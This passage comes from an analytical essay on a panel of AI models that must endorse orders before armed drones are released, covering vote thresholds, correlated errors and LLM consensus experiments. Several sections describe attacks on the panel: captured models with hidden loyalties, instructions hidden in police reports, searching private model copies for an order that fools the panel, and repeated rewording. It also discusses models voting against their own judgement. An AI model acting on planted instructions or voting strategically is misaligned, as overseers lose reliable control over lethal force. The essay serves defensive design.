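To estimate e, testers show the whole panel many illegitimate orders and count how many models endorse each one. To estimate u, they use legitimate orders and count the missing endorsements. Each estimate is a limit that holds with a stated probability. The example from He and Yu allows a 5% chance that the true number of wrong endorsements exceeds e and a 5% chance that the true number of missing ones exceeds u, so both limits hold together with a probability of at least 90%. A gate that controls armed drones would need to allow much smaller chances.

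Small allowances require very large tests. If the number of mistaken endorsements never exceeds e in 500 test cases, testers can be 95% confident only that it would exceed e on fewer than about 0.6% of similar orders. Supporting a claim of one in a million would take about three million cases without a failure. There have been far fewer coup orders than that, so testers would have to invent nearly all the cases. They would also need to know the right answer to each, which is hardest in the cases that matter most. He and Yu found that unsafe approvals fell to 0.3% with their cloud validators, but that figure excludes ambiguous scenarios, and orders issued during an attempted coup would probably be ambiguous.

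He and Yu also suggest renewing the estimates about every 30 days and discarding them as soon as a model, its instructions or its information sources change. A government that puts the newest models into service quickly, as the American memorandum of June 2026 calls for, would therefore have to retest its panel often. When an estimate lapses, they propose either referring decisions to people or raising the threshold to n − f. On a panel of seven with f = 1, the threshold would be six endorsements, so one captured model and one mistaken refusal would block a legitimate order.

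The faction also chooses which order the models judge, which is a more basic difficulty. It can look for the rare order that fools the panel, so test results for the average order are a poor guide to the risk. Suppose one draft in a thousand would persuade five models to endorse an illegitimate deployment. A faction that can run copies of the models in private has a 95% chance of finding such a draft within about 3,000 independent attempts, and it then submits only that one. Keeping the exact model versions secret would make this harder, but employees of the companies that built the models may have access anyway.

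The faction can also give the models instructions directly. The attackers that He and Yu describe hide instructions in a proposal or its supporting evidence, which the validators have to read. In the panel's case, a police report could include a sentence telling any AI system that reads it to approve the deployment. The faction would then control the vote on that order of any model that obeys, even though the model has no secret loyalty and its key is safe.

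In such conditions, an average value of e is no longer safe to use. He and Yu suggest that the designer either set e high enough for the worst case an adversary could construct, or count the models an adversary might influence as captured and raise f. Both options require more models, and neither helps if the same hidden instruction works on the whole panel. He and Yu also recommend including poisoned evidence, hidden instructions and traps aimed at one model family in the main tests, because ordinary cases reveal little about these attacks.

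### Voting on one order or choosing among several

So far the models have answered yes or no to a single order. They could instead choose among several drafts or each write their own. This would make better use of their judgement but also make the panel easier to manipulate.

With more than two options, the usual validity condition allows the panel to adopt a draft that only a captured model supports. Neiger's *Distributed Consensus Revisited* (1993) therefore studies a stricter condition, which requires the outcome to be the choice of at least one honest participant. York University's *Exercise #6* (2008) notes that the two conditions are equivalent for yes-or-no questions. When the honest models agree, both conditions require their answer, and when they disagree, either answer satisfies both conditions because each has an honest supporter.

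The stricter requirement becomes expensive as the number of options, m, increases. Imagine m groups of f models, with each group supporting a different draft. Whichever draft wins, its only supporters are f models, and these could be the captured ones. One more model is enough to prevent this, because some draft must then have at least f + 1 supporters, including an honest one. Agreement with unsigned messages also takes more than 3f models, so the full condition is

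n > f × max(3, m).

Siu, Chin and Yang give this bound in *Reaching strong consensus in the presence of mixed failure types* (1998) as part of a broader result, in which each participant that merely falls silent adds one to the number needed. At first, the only known method that worked with the smallest possible group required exponential computation. In *Efficient and Player-Optimal Strong Consensus*, Fitzi and Garay (2002) found efficient methods that work with a group of that size.

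If messages may be late, the panel can rely on receiving them from only n − f models before it decides. By the same argument, the panel then needs n ≥ (m + 1)f + 1. The table gives the smallest panel that withstands two captured models.

| Number of options | Models needed if messages are on time | Models needed if messages may be late |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 7 |
| 3 | 7 | 9 |
| 4 | 9 | 11 |
| 5 | 11 | 13 |
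| 10 | 21 | 23 |

If each model can write its own order, the number of options is practically unlimited. A panel that accepts late messages might then settle for a draft that is probably some honest model's choice. *Probabilistic Indistinguishability and the Quality of Validity in Byzantine Agreement* (2020) shows that when the choices are widely scattered, seven models with two captured can't guarantee more than a 60% chance of this. The panel would get the same chance by waiting for five drafts, two of them from captured models, and picking one at random.

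Support from one honest model is a weak reason to use force, since that model may be mistaken. A stricter rule would require the outcome to be the honest models' favourite, but captured models can easily swing such a vote. *Exact Fault-Tolerant Consensus with Voting Validity* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with ten participants, three of them captured. Three of the seven honest participants prefer option 0, two prefer option 1, and the other two each prefer something else. The three captured participants all vote for option 1, which wins by five votes to three.

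Xu and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee that the honest voters' favourite wins unless its lead over the runner-up is greater than f. For safety-critical systems, they instead let the vote end without a decision when the lead is too small. A fixed threshold has the same effect on the panel, because the gate stays shut if no order gets five endorsements.

A yes-or-no vote should also cover the whole order. *Exact Byzantine Consensus in Directed Graphs* (2012) describes a method that settles a complicated choice one binary digit at a time, and notes that the result may be a value no honest participant wanted. Voting on an order clause by clause carries the same risk. Suppose seven models vote on an order with four clauses: enter the government quarter, carry live weapons, fire without asking an operator, and stay until the emergency ends. Two models object only to the first clause,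 two only to the second, two only to the third and one only to the last. Every clause gets at least five of the seven votes, so the full order passes, although every model would have refused it as a whole.

### The power of whoever drafts the order

When a panel votes on one stated order, whoever drafts the order chooses what the panel considers. Xu and colleagues warn of the "hazards of dictatorship" in protocols such as PBFT, where the participants can only consent to an entry that one of them has proposed. A model that endorses an order judges it acceptable, but may not think it is the best response or even prefer it to doing nothing.

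A defence minister with sole power to draft orders could use this by asking for drones over the assembly when extra guards at its doors would have been enough. He could also divide a coup into steps that each look reasonable, first moving the drones near the capital, then arming them, then extending their hours. The models could detect the coup only if they saw all the orders in force and judged their combined effect.

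He could also keep resubmitting a refused order in different words. If each version had an independent 1% chance of passing by mistake, 100 versions would give him a 63% chance of success. The gate could limit the number of attempts, and each model could receive a record of earlier refusals. The models would also need evidence the minister had not selected. In He and Yu's cloud system, the agent that proposes a change also compiles the evidence for it, though the validators receive some data directly from the system's trusted controller.

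The minister can block force without capturing any models by never submitting the order, and can block a halt to drones in flight the same way. A rule that lets three of seven models stop the drones is useless if only the minister can propose a halt, so every model should be able to propose one. For orders that start force, the law could let a second office, such as the speaker of parliament, submit drafts too. The two offices might then send the panel contradictory orders, which is another reason to prefer a threshold of five out of seven models over a threshold of four.

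## Choosing the threshold by the cost of each error

The fault bounds rule out some thresholds but usually leave several to choose from. A panel of seven that must withstand one captured model can use any threshold from two to six at a single gate, but only five or six where rival orders and late messages are a danger. Each threshold carries some risk of *wrongful force*, which is releasing force on an illegitimate order, and of *wrongful refusal*, which is failing to carry out a legitimate one. The best threshold depends on how often each mistake would happen and how much harm it would do.

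### The expected loss

Let p be the share of orders reaching the panel that are illegitimate, D the damage from one wrongful use of force, and R the damage from one wrongful refusal. Let pass(k) be the chance that an illegitimate order gets k endorsements, and fail(k) the chance that a legitimate order doesn't. The average loss per order is then

expected loss = p × D × pass(k) + (1 − p) × R × fail(k).

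Raising k makes the first term smaller and the second larger. To find the best k, a designer doesn't need p, D and R separately, only the ratio

β = (p × D) / ((1 − p) × R).

The ratio β compares the damage from wrongful force with the damage from wrongful refusal, weighting each by how often the panel could cause it. If one order in 100 is illegitimate and wrongful force does 990 times as much damage as wrongful refusal, β is only 10, because there are 99 legitimate orders for every illegitimate one. Raising the threshold by one reduces the expected damage when β times the fall in pass(k) is greater than the rise in fail(k).

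### Seven models, one of them captured

Suppose a faction has captured one of the seven models, and that model endorses every illegitimate order and refuses every legitimate one. The other six are honest, but each independently misjudges 5% of legitimate orders and 5% of illegitimate ones. The 5% rate is illustrative.

An illegitimate order already has the captured model's endorsement, so it passes if at least k − 1 honest models err. A legitimate order can get at most six endorsements, so it fails if at least 7 − k honest models err. The binomial distribution gives the probability of each outcome.

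| Threshold k | Honest errors that cause wrongful force | Chance | Honest errors that cause wrongful refusal | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 3.3% | 4 | 0.009% |
| 4 | 3 | 0.22% | 3 | 0.22% |
| 5 | 4 | 0.009% | 2 | 3.3% |
| 6 | 5 | 0.0002% | 1 | 26% |
| 7 | 6 | 0.000002% | 0 | 100% |

Raising the threshold from four to five lowers the chance of wrongful force by about 0.21 percentage points and raises the chance of wrongful refusal by about 3.05 points, so it is worthwhile if β is above about 14. Raising it from five to six lowers the chance of wrongful force by only about 0.0085 points and raises the chance of wrongful refusal by 23 points, so it is worthwhile only if β is above about 2,700.

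Nobody can put an exact figure on the damage from a coup, but five is the best threshold for every β between 14 and 2,700, so a rough estimate of β is enough unless it falls near either end of that range. The estimate must account for how often orders are illegitimate. If one order in 100 is illegitimate, wrongful force must do about 1,400 times as much damage as wrongful refusal before five is better than four, and about 270,000 times as much before six is better than five.

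The best threshold also depends on which way the models tend to err. A strict threshold adds less protection when the models are already cautious. Developers may train models to be wary of anything involving weapons, so suppose each honest model endorses only 1% of illegitimate orders but refuses 20% of legitimate ones. With one model captured, a five-of-seven rule would refuse 34% of legitimate orders. A three-of-seven rule would refuse 1.7% and still let through only 0.15% of illegitimate ones. Raising the threshold from four to five would be worthwhile only if β were above about 12,700.

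### What the theory of two errors proves

Economists worked out the general version of this problem for companies choosing investments. In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) consider a committee that accepts a project if at least k of its n members approve. Members sometimes reject good projects and approve bad ones. They summarize the projects on offer by the same ratio β, with bad projects in place of illegitimate orders.

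A majority rule is best when the two error rates are equal and β is one. The threshold k should be higher when the set of projects is worse, meaning β is higher. It should also rise as the committee grows, but by less than the number of members added. When the error rates are equal, k should rise by one for every two members added.

Sah (1990), in *An Explicit Closed-Form Formula for Profit-Maximizing k-out-of-n Systems*, turned these results into a formula that gives the best k directly. In the panel's terms, let t be a model's chance of endorsing a legitimate order divided by its chance of endorsing an illegitimate one. Let r be its chance of refusing a legitimate order divided by its chance of refusing an illegitimate one. The best threshold is

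k = (ln β − n ln r) / ln(t/r), rounded up.

If a model errs at the same rate, ε, in both directions, this simplifies to

k = n/2 + ln β / (2 ln((1 − ε)/ε)), rounded up.

The formula applies to a panel with no captured models. With ε = 5% and β = 1,000, the second term is about 1.2, so the best threshold is five of seven or eight of thirteen. The margin above half the panel is therefore the same for any panel size. Under the Byzantine rule, the threshold is a fixed share of the panel if the number of captures to withstand grows with the panel. A panel of thirteen, for example, needs a threshold of nine to withstand four captures. On a large panel, preventing contradictory orders may therefore require a higher threshold than balancing the errors does.

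Less accurate models need a higher threshold when wrongful force is the greater worry. If ε is 20% instead of 5%, the best threshold for seven models rises from five to six. Sah also covers the case where a component is more likely to approve something it should reject than something it should approve. Either accepting everything or requiring unanimity then works better than any intermediate threshold. A faction could push the panel towards this condition by submitting only orders with convincing forged evidence, even if the models do well on ordinary tests.

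Models that differ in accuracy should have different weights. *The optimal decision rule for fixed-size committees in dichotomous choice situations* (Ben-Yashar and Nitzan, 1997) derives the best rule for this case, and *Which Voting Rules Elicit Informative Voting?* (Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich, 2002) restates it with a proof. To get a voter's weight, the rule takes the logarithm of its odds of being right in each of the two kinds of case and adds the two results. The total weight needed to authorize force depends on β and the voters' error rates. A model that errs 1% of the time should get about 1.6 times the weight of one that errs 5% of the time, and a model that errs 20% of the time should get about half the weight of the 5% model. Equal votes therefore lose little when the models are similarly accurate, and they avoid making one model an especially valuable target for a faction.

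All these results assume that the voters err independently. By Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich's definition, this means that once the correct answer is known, knowing one voter's judgement doesn't help predict another's. Under that assumption, a designer can make both mistakes as rare as desired by adding voters. Thirteen models with one captured and k = 7 would make each mistake about once in 90,000 orders, compared with once in 450 for seven models and k = 4. Sah and Stiglitz thought companies didn't do this because evaluating projects was costly. For the panel, running more models may be cheap, but finding models whose errors are independent is harder.

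### Models that take the threshold into account

The 5% figure assumes that each model votes according to its own judgement, whatever the threshold. A model that reasons about consequences might not, because its vote matters only if the others leave the order exactly one endorsement short. When voting, it could take into account what that situation would imply.

Under a six-of-seven rule with no captured models and 5% error rates, a model that thinks an order is illegitimate can change the result only if exactly five of the other six endorse it. Counting the model's own judgement, five are then for the order and two against, which makes the odds that the order is legitimate 6,859 times higher than the share p alone would suggest. Unless β is above 6,859, the model can reduce the expected loss by endorsing an order it believes is illegitimate. If several models reason this way at once, the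 strict threshold loses much of its effect.

Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich prove that whenever a panel with equal votes uses a threshold other than the best one, at least one of the least competent voters can improve the result by sometimes voting against its own judgement. Their theorem assumes that the voters agree with the designer about how bad each error is. Models may disagree with the designer, but Kattwinkel and Winter (2024), in *Optimal Decision Mechanisms for Committees*, find that a vote is still the best mechanism when voters are known to favour one of two options.

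A designer can instruct each model to report only its own assessment, and testers can check whether the models comply. The tests should use the panel's real threshold, because a model that knows six of the seven models must agree may endorse force more readily than it would alone.

### When one cause misleads several models

Suppose that one illegitimate order in 100 comes with a forgery that fools every honest model. He and Yu's theorem on common-mode events implies that no threshold can bring the rate of wrongful force below 1%. The table shows the numbers for the panel of seven with one captured model, and compares them with those for a forgery that fools only three of the six honest models.

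| Threshold k | Independent errors only | Forgery fools all six | Forgery fools three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.22% | 1.22% | 1.22% |
| 5 | 0.009% | 1.01% | 0.15% |
| 6 | 0.0002% | 1.00% | 0.007% |

With independent errors, raising the threshold from four to five removes 96% of wrongful force. When the forgery fools every model, the same change removes only about a sixth, and going on to six removes almost nothing. The break-even values of β hardly change, since a higher threshold still stops nearly as many independent errors as before. But it can no longer prevent most of the remaining risk. Halving the frequency of such forgeries would prevent more than twice as much wrongful force as raising the threshold from four to five, without causing any extra refusals.

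A forgery that fools only three models, by contrast, strengthens the case for requiring five votes. With the captured model's vote, the forgery gets four endorsements, which is enough under a four-of-seven rule, but a five-of-seven rule stops it unless another model also errs. Moving to five is then worthwhile once β is above about 3 instead of 14, and moving to six is worthwhile once β is above about 160. A strict threshold therefore helps most when the models share some weaknesses but not all of them.

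Shared errors can also make a strict rule look better in testing. In *Optimal Jury Design For Homogeneous Juries With Correlated Votes*, Kaniovski and Zaigraev (2009) study juries in which every pair of votes is equally correlated. They find a quota at which correlation has no effect on the chance of a correct verdict. Positive correlation lowers that chance under smaller quotas and raises it under larger ones. Under a six-of-seven rule, the panel needs six correct votes to authorize a legitimate order but only two correct refusals to stop an illegitimate one.

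In the extreme case where the six honest models always erred together, still on 5% of orders, wrongful refusal under the six-of-seven rule would fall from 26% to 5%, but wrongful force would rise from 0.0002% to 5%. Testers who used mainly legitimate orders would see fewer wrongful refusals and miss the far more harmful rise in wrongful force.

Adding similar models may not help either. *Aggregation of correlated votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem* proves that when votes are positively correlated, enlarging a jury can make it less accurate until it passes a certain size. He and Yu argue that nominally different models improve the panel only if tests show that fewer of them make the same mistake at once.

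### Limiting repeated attempts

The chances so far are for one order, submitted once. They grow when a refused order can be resubmitted, as with the minister's 100 rewordings, which turned a 1% chance of success into 63%. Sah and Stiglitz analyse the same pattern in what they call a *polyarchy*, where a project that one office rejects goes to the next until some office accepts it. If each office accepts a bad project with probability q, the chance that at least one of m offices does so is

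1 − (1 − q)^m.

A minister who keeps resubmitting turns a strict panel into a lenient polyarchy, with each new draft acting as another office.

The formula also gives the number of attempts a government can allow. Suppose it wants the total chance of wrongful force from one plot to stay below 1%. With one captured model and independent 5% errors, it could allow four attempts under a four-of-seven rule, 116 under a five-of-seven rule, and more than 5,000 under a six-of-seven rule. If each new draft also had a 1% chance of containing a forgery that fools every model, the first attempt would already reach the 1% limit under any of these rules.

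Some refusals are mistakes, and forbidding a second attempt would leave them uncorrected. Allowing two independent attempts under a five-of-seven rule would reduce wrongful refusal from 3.3% to 0.11%, while wrongful force would only double, to 0.017%. Both rates are lower than those for one attempt under a four-of-seven rule. But this comparison holds only if the second judgement is independent of the first. The same models reading the same reports will probably repeat their mistakes, and a faction that sees why they refused can write a more persuasive request. A sensible rule might allow one further attempt, and only with new evidence from a source the applicant doesn't control.

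The gate should limit the number of attempts per incident and period, since a faction could get around a limit on identical texts by changing a few words. Each office that may submit orders also needs its own allowance of attempts. Otherwise a minister who wanted to block a defence of parliament could use up every attempt on badly supported drafts before the speaker submitted a proper one.

Resubmission also changes β, because each draft counts as a separate order when calculating p. If the panel normally sees 99 legitimate orders a year, one plot submitted as a single draft gives a p of 1%. If the plotters submit 100 drafts, p rises to about 50% and β rises a hundredfold.

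### A faction that picks the cheapest route

Treating p as a fixed frequency works for accidents, but a faction chooses when to act and can respond to the threshold. Suppose it knows how much money, time and risk of discovery capturing each model would involve. It can then force an action by capturing the k models that are easiest to capture, or block one by capturing the n − k + 1 easiest.

The following table uses invented prices of 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8 and 12 units for the seven models.

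| Threshold k | Cost of forcing an action | Cost of blocking an action |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 16 | 6 |
| 6 | 24 | 3 |
| 7 | 36 | 1 |

If a coup is worth 15 units to the faction and blocking a lawful defence is worth 5, only a threshold of five makes both unprofitable. The faction would profit from a coup at a threshold of four and from blocking a defence at six. Raising the threshold can therefore lead a faction to switch from staging a coup to blocking a lawful defence, rather than deterring it altogether.

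Replacing the weakest model may be a better use of resources than changing k. Under a five-of-seven rule, replacing the model that takes 1 unit of effort to capture with one that takes 8 raises the effort needed to force an action from 16 to 23, and the effort needed to block one from 6 to 9. Raising the threshold to six instead would increase the effort needed to force an action to 24 but halve the effort needed to block one, to 3. Making the hardest model even harder to capture would achieve nothing at these thresholds, because the faction never needs it. Where one act captures several models, the designer has to estimate the effort of taking the whole capture unit, which may be much less than the sum for its models.

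Honest errors let a faction succeed with fewer captured models. Under a five-of-seven rule, a faction that has captured four models needs only one of the other three to approve its order by mistake, which happens 14% of the time if each errs on 5% of orders. With 20 independent attempts, its chance of success rises to 95%, so it can do without capturing a fifth model. With three captured models, the chance is 1.4% for one attempt and about 25% for 20. Limiting attempts therefore protects the panel against capture as well as accidents.

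Forethought suggests that leaders might consider seizing power only if they see a clear opportunity. If so, making a seizure difficult enough could prevent any attempt. After ten years without an attempt under a five-of-seven rule, officials might conclude that p is close to zero and that the formula now gives a threshold of four. But if the five-of-seven rule deterred the plots, lowering the threshold would bring them back. The designer should use the value of p expected under the threshold being considered, not the value observed under a different threshold.

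### Domestic deployment, external defence and halts

The threshold should depend on the action, because no single value of β fits every use of armed drones. The table shows three rules for the panel of seven, again with one captured model and independent 5% errors. In the row for halts, a wrongful approval is a needless halt, and a wrongful refusal is a failure to halt drones that should stop.

| Action | Endorsements needed | Wrongful approval | Wrongful refusal | Best when β is between |
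|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment inside the country | 5 | 0.009% | 3.3% | 14 and 2,700 |
| Defence against an attack from abroad | 4 | 0.22% | 0.22% | 1/14 and 14 |
| Halting a domestic deployment | 3 | 3.3% | 0.009% | 1/2,700 and 1/14 |

The case for strictness is strongest for domestic deployment. Wrongful force there could end lawful government, and Forethought warns that coup leaders might use AI systems to stay in power indefinitely. A wrongful refusal may leave police, guards and human soldiers to respond, perhaps more slowly and with heavier losses. Legitimate orders to send armed drones over the capital should also be rare, which raises p. A β above 14 is therefore plausible even for someone who thinks a coup is unlikely.

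A threshold of six isn't clearly justified. With one captured model, the panel would refuse about one legitimate order in four. Officials could then reasonably argue for an emergency override, which a faction could later use without capturing any models. If designers want more protection than five endorsements provide, a separate check, such as a court's consent, might be safer than a sixth vote, provided a missing reply from the court couldn't ground the drones for long.

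Refusing a legitimate order can do more harm during a foreign attack. If drones are needed to intercept missiles, a refusal may lead to deaths within minutes and leave no time for a second attempt. The attacker also has a motive to capture models to block the response. With two captured models, a five-of-seven rule would refuse 23% of legitimate orders, while a four-of-seven rule would refuse 2.3%. The four-of-seven rule is less safe against contradictory orders, so it suits a single gate that records what it has released.

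A lower threshold is reasonable only if the gate can distinguish the two kinds of action. Otherwise, a minister could describe the deployment over the government quarter as defence against foreign agents and have it approved with four endorsements. The limits should be physical where possible. For example, the lower threshold could release only interceptors that can strike targets in the air. An order to attack people or buildings abroad shouldn't qualify for the lower threshold just because the target is foreign, since a wrongful strike could start a war.

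When starting a domestic deployment takes five endorsements, the earlier rule for halts requires three to stop it. Failure to halt is then the rare mistake and a needless halt the common one, the reverse of the pattern for starting. This trade-off is right if drones that stay over the legislature without authority do much more harm than drones that leave too early. For external defence, the same rule requires four endorsements to halt, which makes it harder to interrupt an interception by mistake.

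With these numbers and the five-of-seven rule, a lawful deployment has a 3.3% chance of lapsing at each hourly renewal, or 28% over ten hours, if the models judge afresh each time. A second vote before the drones withdraw would prevent some of these lapses, and less frequent renewals would prevent more, but either would also let an unlawful deployment continue for longer.

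## Experiments on whether language models agree, and whether they err together

The calculations so far assume that uncaptured models follow the voting procedure, and most of the examples also assume that these models make mistakes independently. Researchers have tested both assumptions on language models, and both often fail. A designer can deal with the first problem by having ordinary software run the voting procedure, but shared mistakes are much harder to remove.

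### Agreeing on a number

In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave groups of language models a simple agreement problem. Each model, or *agent*, starts with a random number between 0 and 50. In every round it sends the others a proposed number with a short justification, reads their proposals and votes on whether to stop. The game ends when two thirds of the agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. The group succeeds if all the honest agents then hold the same number and at least one of them started with it. No agent has a reason to prefer one number to another.

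Even without traitors, only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded. The agents were two sizes of Qwen3, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The larger one, with 14 billion parameters, succeeded in 67.4% of its runs, and the smaller one, with 8 billion, in 15.8%. Groups of four succeeded more often than groups of sixteen (46.6% against 33.3%). The larger model succeeded in 75.4% of runs when the instructions didn't mention that traitors might be present and 59.1% when they did, although there were no traitors in either case.

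Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four traitors to a group of eight honest agents. Even one traitor made success much rarer. The group usually ran out of time before agreeing on any number, and almost never settled on a bad one. For the panel, this corresponds to traitors blocking decisions but seldom forcing them.

The voting rule doesn't explain this. With eight honest agents and one traitor, stopping takes six votes, which the honest agents can supply on their own. The traitor can prevent a decision only if the honest agents fail to agree or don't notice that they have agreed.

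A few lines of ordinary code would have done better. After the first round, every agent had seen the same list of numbers, so they could have agreed immediately by each adopting the lowest. This would have worked even with traitors, because traitors in this game had to send everyone the same message. But the chosen number might have been a traitor's. The agents failed because they had to improvise a procedure through conversation.

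*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) tested whether a standard procedure would help. The experiments used 15 honest copies of Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, and traitors instructed to push some proposals towards 50 and others towards 0. With 15 honest agents, the rule n ≥ 3f + 1 guarantees that a successful procedure exists for up to seven traitors, but the agents often failed with far fewer. In one set of ten trials per condition, they agreed 70% of the time with no traitors, 10% with two and 30% with four. The higher figure for four traitors than for two shows how noisy ten trials are. With six traitors, the agents never agreed, even when they had 20 or 30 rounds instead of 10.

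Anand and Pappas then put a conventional filter in front of each honest agent. If there were two traitors, the filter deleted the two highest and two lowest proposals before the agent saw the rest. Agreement rose to nearly 100%. The filter also worked when it was set for more traitors than there were. With six proposals deleted from each end, the agents agreed in every trial with zero, two or four traitors, compared with 60%, 30% and 20% of trials without the filter. This is encouraging for a panel because its designer can only guess at an upper limit for f.

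The filter kept working even with more than seven traitors, which is beyond the range the theory covers. Under the theorem, some adversary could defeat any procedure with that many traitors, but these traitors proposed extreme numbers, which the filter deletes, and had no information about the filter. Anand and Pappas point out that a cleverer traitor could evade it by proposing numbers inside the honest range.

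### Models judge, software counts

For seven yes-or-no votes, the filter is equivalent to a five-of-seven threshold. If the votes are lined up with the refusals first and two are removed from each end, the remaining three are all endorsements only if at least five of the original seven were. The gate can apply this threshold without a language model.

The experiments suggest limiting each model to reading the order and the evidence and answering yes or no. Conventional software would do everything else, including signing and sending the answer, counting endorsements and, on a panel that uses PBFT, replacing a leader that has stopped responding. The theorems on Byzantine agreement describe participants that follow a fixed set of steps. Engineers can check that a program does this, but a model following written instructions may do something different each time.

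This arrangement also removes some of the causes of deadlock. A model that only judges an order doesn't need to work out whether the others agree with it, and it doesn't need a warning about traitors. The software still needs an exact answer, so if a model replies with paragraphs of reservations, the software should count the reply as a refusal and not try to interpret it.

### Can confidence replace the one-third limit?

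*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent Systems* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a voting method that gave correct answers with six faulty agents out of seven. The classical bound, n ≥ 3f + 1, allows only two, so the study appears to show that language models can exceed it.

The method attaches a confidence score to each answer. Each agent first adopts the answer of any more confident neighbour, and the group then chooses the answer with the highest average confidence. In the paper's worked example, six agents give 18 as the answer to a school mathematics problem, each with a confidence of 0.005. The seventh gives 6, with a confidence of 0.656, and the group correctly chooses 6.

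Zheng and colleagues got the scores either by asking the model how sure it was or by training a small classifier on the model's internal activity to predict whether its answer was right. With the classifier, the group of agents got all ten problems right in every network layout, both in mathematics and in a safety test. Stated confidence was less reliable. With it, when every agent could communicate with every other, the group got 90% of the mathematics problems right but only 30% of the safety ones.

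These results don't contradict the theorem, which has to allow for participants that lie about everything, including their confidence. The "faulty" agents were weaker models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo working alongside one copy of GPT-4o mini, tested on problems that the stronger model tended to get right and the weaker one wrong. The weaker models gave wrong answers but did not deliberately misstate how unsure they were.

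Suppose six honest models refuse an illegitimate order with a confidence of 0.9, and one captured model endorses it with a claimed confidence of 1. The endorsement wins because it has the higher average confidence. A faction would need to capture only one model of the seven, so this rule is as weak against forcing as a threshold of one.

The classifier is harder to fool because it doesn't rely on what the model says about itself. But it also adds independent evidence about which participants are right, which the classical problem leaves out. Zheng and colleagues trained it on problems with known answers, but a designer would have few real examples of models acting on a planted loyalty. A captured model may also be fully confident about the wishes of whoever controls it. If a classifier could reliably recognise such a model, it would be sensible to remove the model from the panel before any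 vote.

In the study's preliminary test, which did not use confidence scores, fully connected agents raised their average accuracy in mathematics from 63% to 81% by exchanging answers. A panel that keeps its models apart loses this benefit. The panel could let its models share comments on the evidence before they vote, but a captured model's comments could then mislead the others.

### Newer models and what they were asked to do

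Small models account for much of the failure in these games, and newer models do better. Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann (2026), in *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives*, placed 36 agents in a network and asked them to agree unanimously on red or blue within 50 rounds. Half the agents preferred each colour, and each agent could see only its neighbours' choices. An agent earned £0.20 if the group settled on its preferred colour, £0.15 if it settled on the other, and nothing if the group did not agree.

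Six open models reached agreement in 165 of 2,160 games, or 7.6%. ChatGPT 5.6-sol, which the researchers included because of its part in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, agreed in 129 of 180, or about 72%. The two figures aren't quite comparable, since the open models also played under conditions that ChatGPT did not. In earlier experiments of the same kind, groups of people succeeded in 18% to 95% of games, depending on the conditions.

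The shape of the network still affected ChatGPT, the stronger model. It failed in all 30 games when the agents formed nine tight groups of four with few links between groups and could not send messages. In its other five settings, it succeeded in 129 of 150 games. Panel models in separate secure facilities with poor links between them might have the same difficulty if they had to agree by watching one another.

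ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it gave up its preferred colour more readily when most of its neighbours had chosen the other. This helps when either colour will do, but it would be a weakness in judging an order, because a model that copies the majority adds no evidence to the votes it copies. If four models with doubts saw three captured models endorse an order first, some of the four might follow. The software should therefore hide each model's vote from the others until all have voted.

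Other recent models can also reach agreement by conversation. *A Control-Theoretic Approach for Resource-Aware Consensus in Multi-Agent AI* (2026) reports that groups of GPT-5.4-Mini, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 2.5 Flash agents reached consensus after 9, 11 and 14 rounds, respectively. When messages could only travel around a ring, they needed 17, 13 and 18 rounds.

The 41.6% success rate is therefore weak evidence of what a frontier model could do in late 2026. The filter's success is also limited evidence, because the traitors followed simple instructions and told everyone the same thing, whereas a faction would look for the weakest point in the design. The games test whether models can coordinate, which software can do for them, but not whether they can recognise an illegitimate order, because the models only had to agree on a number between 0 and 50.

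### Independent programs that failed together

Engineers discovered the problem of shared error long before language models existed. In the 1970s and 1980s, some hoped to make software reliable by having separate teams write the same program and letting the versions vote. This method relied on the assumption that independently written programs would fail independently, which John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested in a paper published in 1986. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile.

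Knight and Leveson ran all 27 versions on a million inputs. Most versions failed rarely or never, but at least two failed together on 1,255 inputs, far more often than independent failure could explain. Eight versions failed on two of those inputs. The students had worked separately but found the same parts of the problem difficult. A majority vote of all 27 versions would still have been right every time, but a three-version system, which is closer to what an aircraft might carry, would have been less reliable than the individual failure rates suggested.

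Language models have more in common than those students did, because their developers train them on overlapping text with similar methods. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards, one with 349 models and 12,032 questions and the other with 71 models and 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

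| Leaderboard | Same wrong answer | Expected if models chose wrong answers at random |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 42% | 13% |
| Helm (Stanford) | 60% | 33% |

Random choice is a low baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as to models. But models from the same company or with the same basic architecture agreed on wrong answers more often than other pairs did, which suggests that shared origins also contribute.

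Accurate models also shared more errors than inaccurate ones, even when they had different developers and architectures. A government assembling a panel would naturally choose the best model from each of seven developers, but those may be the seven whose remaining mistakes overlap most. Weaker models might make more independent errors, though they would also be wrong more often.

### How many independent votes a panel contains

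Other researchers have put the overlap in terms of votes. If n models have errors with an average correlation of ρ between pairs, the usual formula for their *effective number* is

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Seven models whose errors have a correlation of 0.4 count as about two independent models, and adding more models with the same correlation can't raise that number above 2.5.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer. On 1,000 sentence pairs, the nine models' votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Their majority was right 72% of the time, while independent judges with the same individual error rates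 would have reached about 94%. The best single model did as well as the whole panel.

All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. The nine were unanimous on 319 pairs, and they were right on 91% of those. Some of these errors may be matters of interpretation, since Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed. However, the formula gave a similar result, about 2.5 votes, on a different task where the majority was right 89% of the time.

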